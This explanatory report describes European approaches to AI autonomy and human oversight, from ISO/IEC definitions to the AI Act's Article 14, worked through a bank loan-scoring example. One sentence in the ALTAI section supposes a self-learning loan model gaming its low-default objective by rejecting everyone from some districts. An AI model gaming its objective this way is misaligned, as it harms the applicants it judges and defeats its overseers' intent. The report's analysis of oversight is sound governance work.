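# Autonomy and Controllability of AI Systems: Keeping Human Oversight over Automated Decisions

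## What autonomy, controllability and human oversight mean

European regulators and standards bodies judge whether people can trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system partly by its autonomy and controllability. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person, and controllability is whether people can see, change and stop what it is doing. Human oversight is the work of the people assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. It matters most where the system's output determines something important in someone's life, such as a welfare benefit, a medical diagnosis or a loan.

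The common vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The system's primary output is a prediction, which need not concern the future, and recommendations, decisions and actions can follow from it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses "automated decision-making" broadly. The term covers systems that make decisions affecting people's lives and rights, such as credit approvals, whether they run on machine learning or on fixed rules.

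A bank might use AI to decide loan applications. An applicant enters income, debts and the sum wanted. The system compares these with the records of earlier borrowers and calculates a score, which estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The system approves applications that score above an upper cut-off set by the bank and rejects those that score below a lower one. In both cases a letter goes out although no employee has read the file. Applications that score between the cut-offs go to a loan officer, as do any with contradictory documents. The EDPS recommends the same for welfare systems. When income records conflict with what a claimant declared, the system should alert a member of staff and, where necessary, hand the case over. Out of every 1,000 loan applications, the bank's system might approve 600, reject 250 and send 150 to staff. In ISO/IEC's terms, the score is a prediction,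 the rejection is a decision and the letter is an action.

A system's trustworthiness is too broad to test directly, so standards writers divide it into attributes. ISO/IEC lists robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. An assessor can look for evidence on each, for example by comparing approval rates between groups of applicants to check fairness, or by timing how long an employee takes to halt the system to check controllability. The most important attributes depend on the task. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, puts safety first for driving, but fairness and transparency first for bank lending.

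More autonomy is neither good nor bad in itself, unlike more robustness, which is generally welcome. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, therefore distinguishes four levels of autonomy and calls for an explanation of why the chosen level suits the application.

### The autonomy of systems and the autonomy of people

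The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) contrasts the philosophical sense, the ability to decide the goals of one's actions, with the usual sense in AI, the absence of direct human intervention in real time. European guidance uses both senses, one for AI systems and the other for people. System autonomy is the extent to which an AI system decides and acts without a person's confirmation or supervision. Human autonomy is the ability of users and affected people to understand their situation and to decide and act for themselves.

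The practical requirements for human autonomy come mainly from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight* restates the group's position that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system well enough to make informed decisions about it and, where possible, to challenge it. The group also warned of systems that shape behaviour in ways people hardly notice, including manipulation, deception and conditioning.

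Giving a system more autonomy can reduce the autonomy of the people it affects. The bank's 250 rejected applicants may not know that no employee looked at their files, and if they do not know, they are unlikely to ask for a review. The EDPS describes this lack of awareness as a source of unequal power between the people affected and those who run the system.

Staff can lose autonomy too, even where the system only advises. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, yet according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. This does not prove undue deference, since the officers may have agreed with the tool on the merits. But if an employee accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, which some researchers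 call "quasi-automation". The same problem can arise with the 150 applications that reach the bank's loan officers. If the score appears in large type at the top of the file, an officer may start from it and look for reasons to agree.

### "Autonomous" means more than "automated"

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a process or system is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it is also "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, which means operating under outside constraint. The bank's system is not autonomous by this definition, though it is in everyday speech because it turns people down by itself.

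ISO/IEC arranges these ideas on a scale. *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, includes a version of it. The table paraphrases the levels and adds what each might look like in a bank.

| Level | What the system does | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control | An officer reads the file and decides |
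| Assistance | Helps an operator | A program works out the applicant's ratio of debt to income |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions alone, under outside control | The system checks documents and calculates the score; an officer decides |
| Conditional automation | Performs a specific task continuously while an outside agent stands ready to take over | The system decides while an officer on duty stands ready to step in |
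| High automation | Carries out parts of its mission without intervention | The system decides clear cases and staff decide the rest |
| Full automation | Carries out its whole mission without intervention | The system decides every application |
| Autonomy | Can change its goals or its field of operation without outside control | The system begins selling insurance, or drops the bank's goal for another, with nobody's approval |

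Every level below the last is heteronomous. The bank in the example has reached high automation. If it dismissed its loan officers and let the system decide all 1,000 applications, it would reach full automation, but the system would still not be autonomous because the bank would still set the goal. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product is not autonomous in ISO/IEC's terms, even though the product decides 850 of every 1,000 cases alone.

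bidt points out that ISO/IEC's definition contradicts several others that take the goal as given. The German academy acatech reserves "autonomous" for systems that reach a predetermined goal independently and adapt to the situation without detailed programming. The US standards institute NIST likewise describes an unmanned system as pursuing goals that its operators, or another system, assign to it. ISO/IEC's definition also fits poorly with its own account of an AI system, which works towards human-defined objectives, and it is hard to name a commercial product that belongs in the table's last row.

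Other sources treat autonomy as a matter of degree. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines it in a draft vocabulary for future flight as a scale of human oversight and control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) separates definitions based on missing oversight from definitions based on capability, such as whether a system learns during operation or modifies its own components. The two kinds of definition can rank systems differently. If two loan models decide the same 850 cases without a person, they are equally autonomous under the first kind, but a model that retrains itself every night is more autonomous than a fixed one under the second. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers measure levels of autonomy by the tasks a system performs, by its role towards the user, or by the role left to the user.

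The broad sense of autonomy is more useful for anyone organising oversight, because it does not help the rejected applicant that the system could not have chosen a different goal.

### Control without oversight, and oversight without control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller may be an authorised person or another outside agent, such as a second program that halts lending when rejections suddenly double, so a system can be controllable without a human controller.

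The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight must be deliberate and that it is effective when it makes harm rarer and less severe.

ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but controllability alone does not ensure oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Client advisers had an override function and the authority to use it, but many were in no position to do so. The EDPS recounts that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade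 overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The screens also made it hard to judge whether a classification suited the person.

In the United Kingdom in 2020, by contrast, people were willing to monitor an automated system but had no means to intervene. The exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Such monitoring is not oversight under the EDPS's definition, which includes the ability to intervene.

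Both failures could occur in the same bank. The IT department may have a switch that halts automatic rejections, but nobody on duty at the weekend who knows when to use it. Meanwhile, a loan officer may notice that the system keeps rejecting nurses on temporary contracts but have no way to stop the next rejection letter.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Pratesi and Siebert give the High-Level Expert Group's definitions of three labels for the role people play in relation to a system. *Human in the loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. *Human on the loop* means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. *Human in command* means that people can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social and legal effects, and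 decide whether, when and how to use it.

Other writers use the first two labels differently, which can change what a rule requires. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists apply "in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Suppose a computer proposes a rejection and sends the letter after ten minutes unless an employee vetoes it. That employee can intervene in every decision, which meets the expert group's description of being in the loop. For Baum and Laux, the employee is on the loop,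 because the letter goes out even if the employee does nothing.

By their test, the loan officers are in the loop for the 150 referred applications, since nothing happens until they decide. A supervisor who watches the 850 automatic decisions and can hold back a letter is on the loop. An auditor who reads last month's decisions and has the cut-offs adjusted is also on the loop, but can only improve future decisions. The board is in command because it can withdraw the whole system.

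Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A person can be in the loop without meeting this definition. An officer who must click "approve" on every file, and does so without reading, is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. The same person also cannot easily be both in the loop and an overseer, because someone who helps to produce decisions all day may lack the distance to question them.

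### Why people want oversight

Most arguments for oversight start from the mistakes that AI systems make, such as misclassifying people or reproducing bias, which a person may notice. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A bank that justifies oversight this way would therefore have to compare its lending with and without loan officers. It would count the good applicants whom the system rejected and the officers approved, then subtract the sound decisions that the officers wrongly overturned. People also add errors of their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards report gives the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice on the road, cannot see why the automated car is going so carefully, and takes over.

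A second argument, based on rights and dignity, is that a machine alone should not decide matters that seriously affect people, even if it is usually right. Pratesi and Siebert connect the European Commission's wish to keep a human in the loop with protecting human rights and dignity. By this standard, oversight succeeds if a rejected applicant can get an explanation and reach someone who considers the case and has the power to change the result, even if that person upholds the rejection. Error rates cannot show whether oversight meets this standard.

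Human oversight is also meant to keep someone answerable. Meaningful human control is the idea that AI systems should not make morally consequential decisions without appropriate control by responsible people. To test this, an investigator would take a bad decision and look for a person who had the information, time and authority to prevent it. The EDPS warns against adding a human merely to deflect accountability for what the system decides. A bank officer who has to sign 150 files in a morning can be named as responsible for the decisions but has little chance to prevent a bad one.

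The tests can give different results for the same arrangement. If an audit found that the officers' reviews left the error rate unchanged, a bank that cared only about errors could drop the reviews, but one that thought it owed applicants a hearing would keep them and probably give the officers more time per file.

The amount of oversight needed also depends on the stakes. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advises matching oversight to the context and to the risk for individuals and society, with more formal and robust processes for high risks and lighter ones for low risks. According to the expert group, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

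## How European guidelines set the level of autonomy

The rule that less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on its first draft (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. The first is human agency and oversight. The others are robust and safe technology, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

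The first requirement covers fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. Fundamental rights include non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. Human agency means people can make their own informed decisions when they deal with the system. Oversight protects both, because a person who monitors the system can notice that it discriminates or misleads, and can step in. Before launch, a bank that follows the guidelines would check whether its loan score unfairly disadvantages some groups of applicants. It would also check whether applicants and loan officers understand the system well enough to question it, and decide who oversees it and what that person may do.

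The group names human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as ways to organise oversight, but it does not assign any of them to a particular use. A policy paper published the same day, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), supports the requirements and ties the right degree of control to the system and its field. A system that suggests an unsuitable book does far less damage than one that misdiagnoses cancer, so it may need less supervision. The paper also repeats the rule that less human oversight requires more testing and stricter governance. If the bank takes its officers off 850 of every 1,000 applications, it could compensate by first testing the system on old applications with known outcomes and by requiring the board to approve every change to the cut-offs. The rule does not specify how much extra testing would be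 enough.

The guidelines are not binding, but they influenced the law. *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the requirements in the proposed AI Act to some of the group's seven. Article 14 of the final Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The assessment list of 2020

The 2019 guidelines came with a draft list of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements. Companies and public bodies tested the list in the second half of that year. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, a self-assessment tool called the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), on 17 July 2020. The group recommends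 that a mixed team complete it, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Before they start, the organisation should assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

The questions on agency first require the team to consider if people could be unsure whether a decision came from an algorithm, or whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The team should also have procedures to prevent over-reliance if users might depend on the system too much. For instance, the bank could hide the score until the loan officer has noted a first opinion of the file. Other questions concern attachment, addiction and manipulation, which matter more for a chatbot that befriends its users than for a loan score.

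On oversight, the team first records whether the system learns by itself or acts autonomously, and whether it has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. It may tick as many boxes as apply. The bank could tick all three forms of oversight, since its loan officers, supervisor and board each fill one of these roles. The remaining questions ask whether:

- the overseers have had specific training in oversight;
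- the organisation can detect harmful effects on users or affected people and respond to them;
- there is a stop button, or a procedure for safely aborting an operation;
- the organisation has taken special measures for a system that learns by itself or acts autonomously.

Self-learning needs a separate question because it can make earlier checks worthless. If the bank's model retrained every night on the latest repayments, the system making decisions on Friday would differ from the one staff tested on Monday. The section on technical robustness covers a more specific risk, that a system that keeps learning may find unusual ways to score well on its objective. If the objective were a low default rate, a loan model could achieve it by rejecting all applicants from some districts. The same section calls for a procedure for handling low-confidence outputs. The bank already does something similar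 by referring applications between the two cut-offs to staff.

The list's main weakness is that most of these questions can be answered with a yes or a no. A bank whose officers once watched a half-hour video could truthfully answer that they have had specific training. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The list helps a project team find subjects it has overlooked, but it does not specify how much autonomy to give the system.

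### Rating the need for protection

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) says on its page *AI Assessment Catalog* that the expert group's guidelines, and similar ones from the German government's Data Ethics Commission, are often quite abstract and contain hardly any concrete requirements for companies. The institute wrote its catalogue to fill this gap and published it in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. Developers can use it to document their own systems, and outside assessors to examine someone else's.

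The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, including "autonomy and control". For each dimension, the assessor first rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. For autonomy and control, the rating depends on how strongly the system influences people's ability to perceive a situation and to act. Physical injury and property damage have only a marginal effect on this rating.

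The need for protection is low if the system has little influence of this kind, as with an app that identifies bird calls or plans a route. The assessor can then skip the rest of the dimension. The need is medium if the influence may be strong but is temporary and carries an acceptable risk. Fraunhofer's examples include a fitness app that gives its user guidelines and a news feed that selects articles based on the user's reading habits. The need is high if the influence is strong and lasts for long periods or carries an unacceptable risk, or if the system limits people's ability to perceive a situation or to act. Examples are a program that alters a carer's voice so that patients with dementia believe they are talking to a relative, and a system that helps decide university admissions without the applicants' knowledge. The need is also high for systems that by their nature leave users few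 or no ways to intervene.

The loan system most resembles the admissions example. A rejected applicant may be unable to buy a home or start a business, and the effect can last for years. The bank should therefore rate the need as high, even if it tells applicants about the system. A lender that offers only small loans lasting a few weeks might argue for medium, since the definitions do not specify how long a "long period" is, but it would have to give detailed reasons. Both ratings lead to the same full examination, but the assessor takes the rating into account when judging the remaining risk at the end.

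The full examination covers two risk areas. The first is how tasks are divided between people and the system, which may give the system too much autonomy or its users too little. The second is the information and empowerment of users and affected people, who may not know enough about the system to use it properly or object to it.

### Who does what

To assess the distribution of tasks, the assessor first identifies which abilities the system could take away, and from whom. Fraunhofer gives the example of a lane-keeping system that does not recognise the orange markings at roadworks and could prevent the driver from following the diversion. At the bank, applicants can no longer explain before the decision that their income fell last year because of parental leave. Loan officers now see only contradictory or borderline files, so they lose some of their sense of what an ordinary application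 looks like.

The assessor then describes what would happen if the bank switched the system off, partly or completely, after people had come to depend on it. This includes whether staff could take over its tasks at short notice, and whether they could still do so years later. If an officer needs 20 minutes for a file, the 150 referred applications take 50 hours. Without the system, the other 850 would add about 283 hours. The officers might manage this workload for a day but not for a month.

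Finally, the assessor estimates the material or non-material damage for each ability that people might lose. The bank then sets its objectives. It describes how it intends to divide the tasks, justifies this division by the risks it has found, and weighs the system's autonomy against that of the people involved. More autonomy for the system usually saves people time and effort but reduces their freedom to act, so Fraunhofer wants the choice made case by case, based on the field, the context and the system's reliability.

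### Four levels of autonomy

With these objectives in hand, the bank assigns its system to one of four levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Fraunhofer's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Assists, and starts no further action without a user's confirmation | Take part in every decision | Forecasts, decision support |
| Human in the loop | Acts semi-autonomously, but completes no task without a person's operation or confirmation | Take part in most decisions, can intervene at any time and can correct results afterwards | Face recognition in photos, text suggestions in a messenger |
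| Human on the loop | Completes tasks almost or entirely alone under normal conditions | Mainly supervise, step in when something unexpected happens, and can correct decisions afterwards | Spam filters, automated lending decisions, fraud detection |
| Human out of the loop | Completes tasks alone under all conditions, including errors | Decide whether to use the system, and perhaps set it up | High-frequency trading, robot vacuum cleaners |

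The two lowest levels are hard to tell apart because the system needs a person's confirmation in both. Fraunhofer's description of human in the loop is also not quite consistent. Fraunhofer says the system completes no task without a person, but also that people take part in only "most" decisions and can later correct those made automatically. In practice, the important boundary is between these two levels and human on the loop, where decisions take effect without anyone's confirmation.

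Fraunhofer uses some of the expert group's labels with different meanings. In the expert group's definition, a human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor its operation, but need not be able to reverse an individual decision. Fraunhofer's definition requires that people be able to correct, override or compensate for a decision afterwards. Suppose the bank had an analyst who studied monthly statistics and proposed better cut-offs, but nobody who could reopen a rejected application. The human would be on the loop under the expert group's definition but out of the loop under Fraunhofer's.

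Human in command is not a level of autonomy, so it does not appear on Fraunhofer's scale. Someone can be in command of a simple calculator or a fully automatic trading system. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who decides whether to use it, is in command by the expert group's definition but out of the loop by Fraunhofer's. An organisation that reports having "a human in the loop" or "a human in command" should therefore state which definition it uses and what the person can actually do.

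In road vehicles, the overseer's role changes with the level of autonomy. The JRC uses the industry's scale from 1 to 5, on which the person in the car is a driver at levels 1 and 2, a backup driver at level 3 and a passenger at levels 4 and 5. A passenger who only enters the destination is out of the loop on Fraunhofer's scale. People outside the car also have some control over it, and the JRC sees a risk of abuse because pedestrians may step into the road knowing that the car will stop.

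### Choosing a level for the loan system

Fraunhofer classifies automated lending decisions as human on the loop only if people can override them afterwards. Otherwise, the human is out of the loop. The bank could use the same score and cut-offs in both cases. The difference is whether staff can reopen a rejected applicant's file and approve the loan.

Fraunhofer recommends comparing several designs, and the bank has other options. If officers decided every application with the score as an aid, the system would be under human control, and the work would take about 333 hours per 1,000 applications. The bank could also let the system approve clear cases and leave every possible rejection to an officer. Officers would then decide 400 files in about 133 hours. This compromise is attractive because an officer would consider every rejection before it was sent. The bank in the example keeps its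 automatic rejections, which leave officers 50 hours of work, and so chooses human on the loop. The hours saved are not enough to justify this choice. The bank also needs evidence that the automatic rejections are reliable, and it has to make later correction a real possibility.

The bank can reverse a rejection fairly easily, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat the loan was meant for, which is presumably why Fraunhofer mentions compensation as well as correction. An approval is much harder to take back once the customer has signed and received the money. If the bank wants a human on the loop for approvals too, it needs a pause between the decision and the contract so that a supervisor can stop a doubtful loan.

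In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) apply the catalogue to foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. They find that autonomy can be judged only for a specific application, not for the underlying model, because the system's purpose and its users' options are settled only in the application. The bank might use the same language model to draft letters that an officer checks and to answer customers' emails without a check. The drafting would be under human control, but the email replies would have a human on the loop at best.

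### Measures that keep people in charge

A chosen level of autonomy needs arrangements that put it into practice. Under the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the bank should first document which groups it involved in dividing up the tasks, whether it gave them a description of the system, and how it dealt with their opinions. Loan officers and a consumer organisation would be obvious choices. The bank should also record when staff may decide not to use the system, which of the system's decisions they can correct, and what they need to know to do so.

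Users and affected people need a way to complain if the system restricts their ability to understand a situation or to act. The bank has to name the office that evaluates complaints and explain what they can lead to, including whether the system can be changed or shut down as a result. This requires more than an ordinary customer hotline, because if 30 nurses on temporary contracts complain about their rejections, someone has to be able to change how the system treats temporary contracts as well as reopen the 30 files.

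Role-based rights determine who may do what. The bank might allow every loan officer to overturn a rejection, only a senior officer to stop an approval, and only the risk department to change a cut-off. It then has to ensure that nobody else can take these actions. Such limits prevent misuse, but they can make oversight slow or ineffective. If only the head of department could overturn rejections, the system would nominally have a human on the loop, but nobody could do so while that person was on holiday.

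To supervise the system, the bank needs a defined process, tools for checking that the system is working properly, and a description of the skills staff need. Staff should be able to recognise errors and deviations from normal operation, and know how to respond. In the loan example, a supervisor might see the daily rejection rate for each type of employment, with instructions to call the risk department if one of the rates jumps. The bank also has to plan for shutting down all or part of the system.

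In a separate analysis of the risk area of information and empowerment, the assessor considers how people could use or supervise the system wrongly, whether its appearance could lead them to trust it too much or become attached to it, and what harm could follow if they did not know the business interests behind it. Over-trust also matters for the choice of autonomy level. Fraunhofer warns that users who overestimate a system may stop supervising it sufficiently, giving it more autonomy than intended. If the bank's officers slipped into quasi-automation, the system would in effect decide the 150 referred applications as well, even though no document had changed.

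The countermeasure is to give each group the information it needs. Fraunhofer uses the example of a bank, where employees who supervise a credit-checking system need details about its operation that customers may not. Applicants should learn that the bank uses AI, what the system is for, what its risks are, how they can complain and whether they can have a person deal with their case instead. Staff need a manual, which the bank should review at least once a year, and instructions for exceptional situations. The risk determines how firmly the bank must ensure that people know all this. A reference document may be enough for some information, while other information calls for training and a test.

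The assessor then judges the remaining risks together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A system can pass with an unmet requirement, but the assessor has to document it. Suppose the bank had done everything except set up the pause before the contract. The assessor might call the remaining risk acceptable if few borrowers were wrongly approved and the bank helped those who could not repay. A missing complaint channel would be harder to accept because the need for protection is high. Last, the assessor weighs the dimensions against one another. A gap in one dimension can be acceptable if it is limited and a conflict with another dimension makes it unavoidable.

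### What the method leaves open

The main strength of this procedure is that someone has to choose a level and write down the reasons. An auditor can then compare the document with what the bank does. If the bank has written that every officer can overturn a rejection, the auditor can ask an officer to overturn one. The expert group's list doesn't require a statement this detailed, so an outsider has less to check.

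The procedure deliberately sets no numerical threshold for acceptable autonomy. Fraunhofer wants to cover every possible use of AI, and a limit that suited one use would be too lax or too strict for another. A mistake matters less in a program that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in one that verifies signatures on contracts. Those who apply the catalogue are therefore expected to set their own criteria, with numbers where possible, and to justify them. Suppose officers reread 100 automatic rejections and would have approved eight. If the bank had set its limit at five, it would have to improve the system or reduce its autonomy, while a competitor with a limit of ten could keep the same system unchanged. Both could pass if their assessors accepted the reasons, so two systems with the same level of autonomy and a positive assessment are not necessarily equally safe for applicants.

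The measures for autonomy and control also require rather little evidence. They call only for documentation and descriptions of processes, while some measures elsewhere in the catalogue call for test reports. An application can even pass before it goes into operation, based on processes that are only planned, although Fraunhofer adds that an assessment during operation should check whether they work. A bank could describe its supervision perfectly and never find out whether the supervisor notices a faulty rejection. The EDPS considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems too optimistic, and warns that organisations that accept them uncritically may set up flawed oversight.

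Human oversight is harder to test than software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that standards and quality thresholds can work for documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, but that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective human oversight. Even for cars, which have comparatively advanced test procedures, the JRC found in 2022 that scenarios for assessing human agency and oversight were lacking.

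A single autonomy level also omits when and how people exercise control. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo agree with several criticisms of using autonomy levels to understand human control. The paper divides control by time into design decisions before deployment, operational decisions during it and review afterwards. It also considers it critical to distinguish between control through governance, through the way people and technology work together, and through engineering. On Fraunhofer's scale, a supervisor who holds back a rejection letter and an officer who reverses the rejection three weeks later both count as a human on the loop, although they protect the applicant in very different ways. The bank can record these differences by noting, next to the level, who can intervene, when and with what effect.

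The catalogue also mentions that professionals may lose their skills when they use AI, and that it may become unclear who is responsible for a decision, but it deliberately leaves both aside as higher-level issues. Omitting the loss of skills is awkward, because the chosen level, human on the loop, works only if the officers can recognise a bad rejection. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers build and maintain this skill by doing the work that the system takes over, so a better system can lead to weaker oversight. Mock and colleagues later added the loss of rarely used skills to the risks in this dimension.

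The rest of the catalogue partly remedies this by requiring the assessor to ask whether staff could take over the system's tasks in the long term. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks more directly whether the system could deskill the workforce and what the organisation has done about it, though it lists these questions under societal well-being rather than oversight. To act on both sets of questions, the bank could give each officer a few ordinary applications every week to decide without seeing the score. This would keep officers in practice and show the bank how often they disagree with the system.

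Responsibility is harder to add. The role plan shows who may overturn a rejection, but not who is responsible for a rejection nobody reviewed. If the system wrongly rejects an applicant who never complains, no officer has made a mistake under the plan, because none had a duty to open the file. The bank would have to make a person responsible for the automatic decisions as a whole, with the authority to change the cut-offs or return the decisions to staff.

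## What the AI Act requires

From 2 December 2027, a bank in the EU that uses AI to score loan applicants will be legally required to assign capable people to oversee the system. This duty comes from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classifies as "high-risk". Article 14 covers what a high-risk system must allow its overseers to do, and Article 26 covers what the organisation using the system must do.

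The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a bank buys its loan system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

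A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For example, if the bank had software that sorted customers into groups for advertising and began using those groups to decide who gets a loan, it would have to meet the provider's requirements for that software, including Article 14.

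### Why the loan system is high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk, with some exemptions, if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. The listed uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores, except when the system is used to detect financial fraud.

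The draft guidelines, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, cover borderline cases. Consumer loans and mortgages fall within the listed use. So does a score that a credit agency calculates and passes to a bank, even though the agency doesn't make the lending decision. A system that assesses only companies falls outside, as does one that only values the house offered as security. The draft also excludes special loans for leisure or travel, on the grounds that they are not essential services. A provider relying on this exclusion would have to show that its system serves only such loans. The bank in the example also lends to home buyers, so its system is high-risk.

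In the European Commission's reading, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which adding staff does not change. If the bank stopped all automatic decisions and had officers decide all 1,000 applications using the score only as advice, the system would still be high-risk. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to avoid being classified as high-risk.

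Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a minor role. These systems perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment, improve work a person has already finished, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Human involvement can support an exemption only by showing how little the system does. A program that files payslips and bank statements in the right folders might qualify. The loan score would not, because the draft treats scoring as more than a procedural task and a specific evaluation of a case as more than preparation.

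The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, as credit scoring does. Even the filing program would lose its exemption if it were part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influenced the loan decision. The draft extends this rule to linked AI agents.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter issue *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. In early December 2026 the text was apparently still a draft. The guidelines' status matters little for the bank, because both the entry on credit scoring and the rule on profiling are in the Act itself.

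### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. Tests before launch therefore cannot replace oversight afterwards. A bank's loan system, for example, needs a screen on which the bank's overseers can follow its decisions, and a log file that only the vendor's engineers can read would not be enough.

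Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a loan system, the obvious risk is discrimination. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, such as a branch manager looking up the loan scores of the bank's job applicants. Article 14(2) particularly mentions risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight supplements those requirements, so the provider cannot leave a known bias in the model for loan officers to catch.

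Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It does not prescribe a level of autonomy or a number of overseers. A system that decides 850 of every 1,000 applications alone needs more oversight than a system that only advises officers, but neither the Act nor the expert group's guidelines specify how much more.

The provider has to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a function that holds back rejection letters for a day, leave measures to the deployer, such as a limit on the number of files an officer reviews in a day, or do both. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, interprets this to mean that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer implements them. The provider therefore has to specify what the deployer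 should do, rather than just stating in the manual that oversight is the deployer's responsibility.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for overseers. The table paraphrases them and adds an example for each.

| What overseers must be able to do | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | An officer knows that the model learned from few self-employed borrowers, and sees a warning when rejections jump |
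| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system | Training and on-screen reminders warn officers that a low score can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | An officer knows that the score is an estimate, and sees which entries lowered it |
| Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An officer approves an applicant whom the system rejected |
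| Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | A supervisor stops the automatic decisions, and new applications wait for staff |

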